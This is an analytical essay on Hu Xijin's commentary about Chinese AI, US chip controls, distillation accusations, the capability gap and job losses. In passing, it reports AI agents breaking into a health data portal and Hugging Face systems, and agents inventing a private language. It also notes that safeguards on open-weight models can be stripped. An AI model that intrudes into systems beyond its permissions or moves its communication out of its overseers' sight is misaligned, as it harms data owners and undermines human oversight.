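In a July 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He went into more detail at a private meeting with investors in May 2026, according to a transcript that spread online in July. Huxiu warns that software produced the transcript from a recording and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. However, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (Li Lei and Wen Menghua, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript.

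According to the transcript, DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, around a tenth or less of what the leading American companies had. Amodei's essay had cited reports of 50,000 such chips in early 2025, but the two numbers may not be comparable, since the transcript's figure would count a weaker H20 as only a fraction of a chip. Liang thought even the gap in talent came from the shortage of compute, because researchers who can run fewer experiments learn less.

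He was optimistic about Chinese chips. He said their reputation for poor software could change within a year, and that the real bottleneck was how many of them China could make. Hu would like the prediction about software, but the American ban on chipmaking equipment is meant to prolong the shortage of chips.

### Kimi K3 and the accusations of 2026

Hu next became enthusiastic about Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in mid-July 2026. In *新惊雷！中国“刚刚抹去了美国的AI领先”* (2026), an article of 18 July, he called it as big a shock as DeepSeek. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model in the world. It came first in a public ranking of models' ability to build web pages, scoring 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Users produce this ranking by choosing between two models' work, and on the usual scale a 48-point lead means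 winning about 57% of the comparisons. Hu also cited a coding task that cost $0.94 with Kimi K3 and $2.75 with Fable 5.

He thought Chinese companies were starting to go from chasing rivals with cheaper products to leading on both technology and cost. He also reported Moonshot's admission that K3 was slightly weaker overall than Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. His case was stronger on price. A company that needs a good model at a third of the cost may not care that a better one exists, and it can run K3 on its own computers.

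In response, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, repeated an old accusation on 22 July, saying that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. Kratsios also suggested that Moonshot had gained access to restricted Nvidia servers by deception. Hu warned Liang, Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin and their core colleagues to stay away from the United States and its closest intelligence partners, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He wrote that the Americans might arrest them on invented charges of stealing intellectual property, according to 快科技's *别重蹈覆辙！胡锡进喊话kimi、DeepSeek掌门人杨植麟、梁文锋* (2026). He allowed that this might never happen. Canada's arrest of Meng Wanzhou had nonetheless given Chinese executives some reason to worry about it.

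On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA widened the accusation to six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies said the companies had been extracting data from American models through huge numbers of requests since late 2024, and that this was central to how the companies built their own models. They also said the Chinese government probably knew. Hu answered the next day in *胡锡进：美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域“拼命”的那股邪劲* (2026). He cited the companies' statements that they had developed their models independently, and extended his travel warning to all of China's leading AI specialists.

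This time Hu Xijin had a better argument than a chatbot's denial. He wrote that Europe and Japan can buy the best chips and use every American model without restriction, yet they have produced no general-purpose model as competitive as China's. If copying were enough, they should have produced one too. Hu Dingkun (2026) makes a related point in *正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行*, a commentary in the official Science and Technology Daily. Citing Moonshot's technical report, the commentary credits new ways of handling long texts and other design changes with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor.

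These arguments show that distillation can't be the whole explanation, but not that it didn't happen. A company with excellent engineers can also train on a rival's answers, which saves the engineers a lot of work. DeepSeek's own account is more careful than Hu's. During the review of its *Nature* paper, the company said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but accepted that V3's training text came from the web and would have included some AI-generated material. That leaves open how much the later Chinese models benefited from American ones. If the agencies are right about the large numbers of requests, that would show that companies collected the answers, but not how much the answers improved their models.

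The answer matters for the AI race as well as for the legal question. A developer that relies on distillation has to wait for the American model to come out before learning from it, so it would tend to stay a little behind. A shortage of compute could produce the same lag.

### How many months behind

Five days after that article, on 14 September, Hu gave his own estimate of the gap in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), a reply to Amodei's call for the most advanced AI development to slow down. He wrote that China's basic computing power was far below that of the American laboratories, but that its models were about as capable as the best American ones, or "only 3 to 6 months" behind. He compared American AI to an enormous head on a body whose arms and legs had not kept up, and said Chinese AI was growing together with the rest of its body because it was cheap and widely used.

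According to Hu, Amodei wanted tighter bans on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation and better protection against the theft of model weights. Hu believed Amodei was sincerely worried about AI getting out of control but also wanted to use geopolitics to achieve what he couldn't in the market. Anthropic does compete with Chinese developers, so Hu's suspicion of Amodei's motives is reasonable. But Hu's title calls the slowdown a cage for Chinese AI. Chip controls can be part of a cage only if Chinese developers need the chips, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the controls make China stronger.

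Hu's estimate of three to six months is close to one he had quoted in July from Britain's AI Security Institute, as reported by the Financial Times. The institute put Chinese companies six to ten months behind their American competitors in 2025 and only four months behind by the following summer. Liang thought the gap was longer: Levi Li's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (2026) gives his estimate as six to 18 months, while Ifeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) gives it as 12 to 18 months. Liang was speaking two months before K3 came out, and he was considering the resources behind the models as well as their test scores. He is also better placed to judge those resources than Hu, who says in the September article that he is not an AI expert.

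A four-month gap means the best Chinese model can do roughly what the best American model could do four months earlier. If both sides are improving faster, the gap can stay at four months while the difference in ability grows. The gap also depends on the test. K3 came first for web pages, second on one general index and third on another, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they were still some months behind the leading American models, which are closed. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index on 3 December. Hu was right that the controls had not kept China out of the race, and his estimate of three to six months is reasonable. But he went too far in July when he claimed that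 the difference had become negligible and that Chinese models were even starting to overtake.

Hu's most recent comments focus less on who is ahead. In January 2025 Feng Ji, who produced the Chinese video game Black Myth: Wukong, wrote that DeepSeek might change the nation's fortune. In November 2026 Feng published a long essay about AI taking over almost all intellectual work, and Hu called it the sternest of warnings. Hu wrote that the extreme case might not happen, but that the worry was far from groundless and people shouldn't assume AI would naturally create large numbers of new jobs as earlier technologies had. Ifeng's *胡锡进：防止AI变成“人类之癌”，保护工作岗位刻不容缓* (2026) also reports that he named corporate interests and competition between countries among the reasons AI might get out of control.

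## Where Hu agrees with Beijing and where Hu departs from it

Hu's belief that chip controls will make China stronger is also the Chinese government's public position. At a press conference in March 2025, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said, "Where there is blockade, there is breakthrough." Nover reports in *How DeepSeek changed China's AI ambitions* that Wang compared Chinese science and technology to Nezha, a mythological hero who soars into the heavens.

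Two months later, China's Commerce Ministry sounded much less cheerful, after the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips might break American export rules. *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"* (Bishop, 2025) quotes the ministry's 21 May statement, which said the Americans were trying to ban advanced Chinese chips worldwide and were "seriously harming the legitimate rights and interests of Chinese enterprises". The statement added that anyone who helped to enforce the American measures might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. Bishop points out that a company outside China now risks breaking American law if it uses these chips, and Chinese law if it then cooperates with Washington.

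Wang was raising morale, while the ministry was making a legal complaint, which has to show harm. Their statements are consistent if the controls hurt Chinese companies now but help them later, which is roughly Hu's view too. That view is hard to refute, because its supporters can count any bad news as temporary pain and any good news as the promised breakthrough.

Hu draws an unusual conclusion from the official optimism. In a blog post of 10 October 2025, translated as *Hu Xijin calls for tolerance and freedom under China's constitution*, he wrote that the American chip blockade was "gradually being overturned" and that China had never been more confident. He argued that a country this secure could discuss its problems more openly, tolerate more foreign criticism and allow its people more freedom, all under the Party's leadership.

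He can also be more belligerent than officials. On 9 September 2026 he said a report by CNAS, an American think tank, recommended that Washington consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China looked likely to reach artificial general intelligence first. Hu wanted Chinese commentators and think tanks to reply that China would then strike targets on American soil. The same day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to American accusations about AI by telling Washington to stop making false ones.

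### DeepSeek and the charge of copying

On 30 January 2025 Reuters reported that a provincial office in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, had warned against triumphalism. Hu had boasted about DeepSeek that week, but on 29 January he also conceded that China's technology as a whole was behind America's, so his position was fairly close to the office's advice.

Much of the national state media was not modest about DeepSeek. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American group that tracks Russian and Chinese state messaging, found Chinese state media calling DeepSeek's launch the "Sputnik moment for AI" and mocking the United States and Europe for failing to keep up. So the warning from Zhejiang is poor evidence of a national policy of modesty.

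The Alliance also found that the state-linked accounts it monitored ignored OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek had misused its data, though they commented on other disputes. They criticised the US Navy for banning its personnel from using DeepSeek, and Global Times suggested that the United States was involved in cyberattacks on the company. Unlike these accounts, Hu discussed OpenAI's accusation and asked DeepSeek's own chatbot about it.

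The official accounts had good reasons to keep quiet. A denial would have spread the accusation to people who hadn't heard it, and officials may not have known how DeepSeek trained its models. If the accusation had turned out to be true, Hu would have embarrassed only himself. The Alliance's finding covers only one week of posts by the accounts it follows, so it doesn't rule out official replies elsewhere.

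By 2026 the state had joined the argument. On 25 June People's Daily (2026) complained that American institutions, companies and politicians were smearing China's AI industry. After the American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September, Mao said that China's progress in AI came from technological self-reliance. Hu quoted her with approval and added his own argument about Europe and Japan. He spoke about this dispute before the government did, and later defended the government's position at greater length than it had.

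### AI risk and talks with Washington

China announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, promising to guide AI's safe development around the world. At the World AI Conference a year later, Xi Jinping said people should guide AI "with human wisdom and international consensus", according to Chen and Gu's Global Times article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026).

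According to CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, the two governments have talked about AI on and off since 2023. Their first formal dialogue took place in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden confirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Xi and Trump agreed in Washington to set up a new dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

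They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". It is hard to find a dated comment by Hu on the Shenzhen talks, but he had stated his general position in September. In a single paragraph, he wrote that China and the United States needed to communicate and that China should answer every American sanction in kind. People's Daily had combined the same two messages in June, calling for cooperation on AI while accusing Americans of obstructing it.

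Hu also thinks the dangers of AI are real. In his September reply to Amodei, he wrote that the risks of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might be growing faster than their usefulness. He said nearly everyone he knew who used an agent called OpenClaw, or planned to, had put it on a separate computer so it couldn't steal their bank passwords. He repeated stories of agents founding a religion and inventing a private language, but admitted that not all of them had been officially confirmed.

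Hu rejected the idea that these dangers could be separated from the rivalry between the two countries. He argued that AI was embedded in geopolitics, so any slowdown would become a tool for Washington. This worry is reasonable if American companies and officials design the slowdown alone. It is less convincing against an agreement that binds both sides, which talks between the two governments could produce.

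In the same article, Hu dismissed as "pure nonsense" the claim that Chinese open-weight models are more likely to get out of control than closed American ones. The claim deserves a better answer, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. Hu could have pointed out that some of the worst known incidents involved a closed American company. CCTV reports that one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian health data portal in June 2026 and that others entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

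Officials also use "AI safety" to mean political security, a sense that hardly appears in Hu's warnings. In *How China Sees AI Safety*, Colville examined standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. Developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update them at least monthly. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Colville concludes that the Party puts its own political security first. Hu mostly warns about agents that disobey their users and about people losing their jobs.

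### Protecting jobs

Hu departs furthest from the official enthusiasm for AI on employment. In August 2026 he said he would boycott short dramas made entirely with AI and asked the public to join him. He also opposed putting large numbers of driverless taxis on the roads, though he accepted small trials, Ifeng reports. On 3 October he proposed making some occupations protected zones and raising taxes on AI companies that outcompete human workers. He wrote that it would be "naked social Darwinism" if AI made a small elite rich and left most people without work.

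This fits badly with what he wrote about Amodei. There he counted low prices among the strengths of Chinese AI and accused American companies of wanting to slow down "AI+", the Chinese government's programme for spreading AI through the economy. He can hold both views if AI only helps people do their jobs, but the low prices he admires also make it attractive to replace them with AI.

Hu was careful about whom he blamed. In August he criticised capital, and on 7 November he wrote that China, as a socialist country, should be able to balance technology and employment better than anyone else. That post began with a video about Americans smashing food-delivery robots. Hu acknowledged that the real vandals were mostly annoyed that the robots blocked the way and bumped into people, and that whoever adapted the story had exaggerated the threat to jobs. He still took the video's appeal as a sign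 of what the public feared.

### Global Times without Hu

Global Times has continued to publish Hu's argument about chips since he left. In February 2025 it published *What US should grasp from DeepSeek's technological leap*, a column by Ding Gang, a senior editor at People's Daily. Ding compared restricting hardware to blocking a main river while ignoring countless small streams. He also wrote that companies short of resources often innovate more, which is close to Hu's view.

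The paper's news reports are more cautious than Hu's posts. In *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*, published the day after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026, Zhang (2026) quoted Chinese analysts who blamed political pressure and predicted that tighter controls would not stop Chinese innovation. She didn't repeat Hu's claim that American intelligence had leaked material about Huang, and she credited Reuters for the report of chips held up in Hong Kong, which Hu had not done. When Nvidia took Huang back, the Foreign Ministry declined to comment, according to a China.com headline.

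Ten days after Zhang's article, Global Times published a more informative one, *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). In it, Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute estimated that the Nvidia chips already in China could sustain companies' current operations for six to 12 months. He said the hard part would be training the next generation of models on Chinese chips, because a training run can last months and needs a reliable cluster of several thousand chips, sometimes tens of thousands.

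Chen still expected the controls to help Chinese chipmakers, but he identified what work China still needs foreign chips for. Hu rarely makes that distinction, and his case would be better if he did.

### The silence of 2024

Hu's most serious known trouble with the authorities since leaving the paper concerned the economy. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting on long-term reform. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that Hu noticed the resolution omitted the slogan "public ownership as the mainstay" of the economy. The Party had used it after a similar meeting in 2013 and in important documents since. On 22 July Hu called the change "undoubtedly historic" and wrote that private and public ownership had become truly equal in status.

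The post disappeared, and Hu stopped posting five days after publishing it. Analysts in China and abroad soon concluded that the authorities had punished him for contradicting the Party line, according to Global Voices. RealTime Mandarin also mentions a theory that he had offended the wrong person with his comments on a scandal. Hu told a Hong Kong news outlet that he didn't want to say anything. The plenum post is the more likely cause because it claimed to explain a central Party document and was deleted, but no official has publicly confirmed this.

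He returned around the start of November without explaining his absence. The China Media Project found him praising 5,000 years of Chinese civilisation after visiting revolutionary sites on a road trip through Henan and Shanxi. His column had kept its prominent place on the Global Times homepage throughout his absence, though nothing new appeared in it. This suggests the authorities wanted to discipline him but keep him.

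### Whether Hu speaks for officials

On one reading, Hu says what officials think but prefer not to say. His past contacts with the foreign ministry and the security services support this reading, as does his ability to threaten retaliation in terms a spokesperson would avoid.

The plenum post is hard to explain on this reading, because someone with good access to the leadership should have known how it wanted its own resolution understood. Hu was also wrong about Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, when he wrote that Chinese forces could shoot down her plane if other tactics failed. She landed safely. The nationalist blogger Chairman Rabbit, quoted by What's on Weibo, complained that Hu spoke only for himself and lacked accurate information on some major issues, yet attracted attention because people thought he had a special channel to the authorities.

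The other reading is that Hu is a commercial commentator who follows public feeling within limits. Fang Kecheng, the Chinese University of Hong Kong professor who called him a symbol of commercial nationalism, said Hu had found a way to "please the party leaders and win the market". Hu's posts about jobs fit this reading well. He took up a popular fear, which he said in October he had been hearing in chat groups and at holiday dinners, and directed the anger at companies.

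Hu's complaints about censorship are less consistent with Beijing's position. He has made them for years, and they have sometimes got him into trouble. In 2019, while still an editor, he wrote in a post that tighter internet controls were hampering even Global Times and that "This country is not fragile". The post soon disappeared, McCarthy reported in the South China Morning Post. In February 2023 he called Vladimir Putin too reckless over Ukraine and then deleted the post, according to reports translated by MEMRI.

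In a Weibo post of 14 October 2025, translated as *Hu Xijin: Silence is not gold*, Hu described university teachers, managers and state employees who no longer dared to post anything personal. On 8 November, China's Journalists' Day, he criticised local governments that keep reporters away from an incident and then issue a brief notice in white text on a blue background, a practice he called "highly unacceptable", according to the China Media Project. In the same post he described journalists as a supporting force for social order under the Party's leadership.

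Blaming local officials is fairly safe, since the central leadership often blames them too. But central policy did not move toward the more relaxed online atmosphere Hu had been asking for. Three weeks later, Xi led a Politburo study session on controlling the internet, and Xinhua's *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance* (2025) reported his call for a "clean and correct atmosphere" online.

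That month he also broke with state media over Japan. On 12 November he had called the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, an evil witch. By 25 November he was warning against exaggeration and criticising official media for harsh language about Japan that he said didn't reflect the actual situation. If his nationalism were purely commercial, he would have had little reason to calm a profitable quarrel. He had earlier spoken out against hatred of America and Japan and argued that China should stabilise its relations with the whole West, according to Pekingnology's *Hu Xijin laments hate against America & Japan*.

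The commercial reading is still the better one, as long as it includes some convictions of Hu's own. He has long wanted both a strong Party and a more relaxed society, and he pushes for the more relaxed society as far as the censors let him. But critics call him "Frisbee Hu", after a dog that fetches whatever the Party throws. When he came back to Weibo in 2024, the most-liked comment was from someone delighted to be able to walk the dog again.
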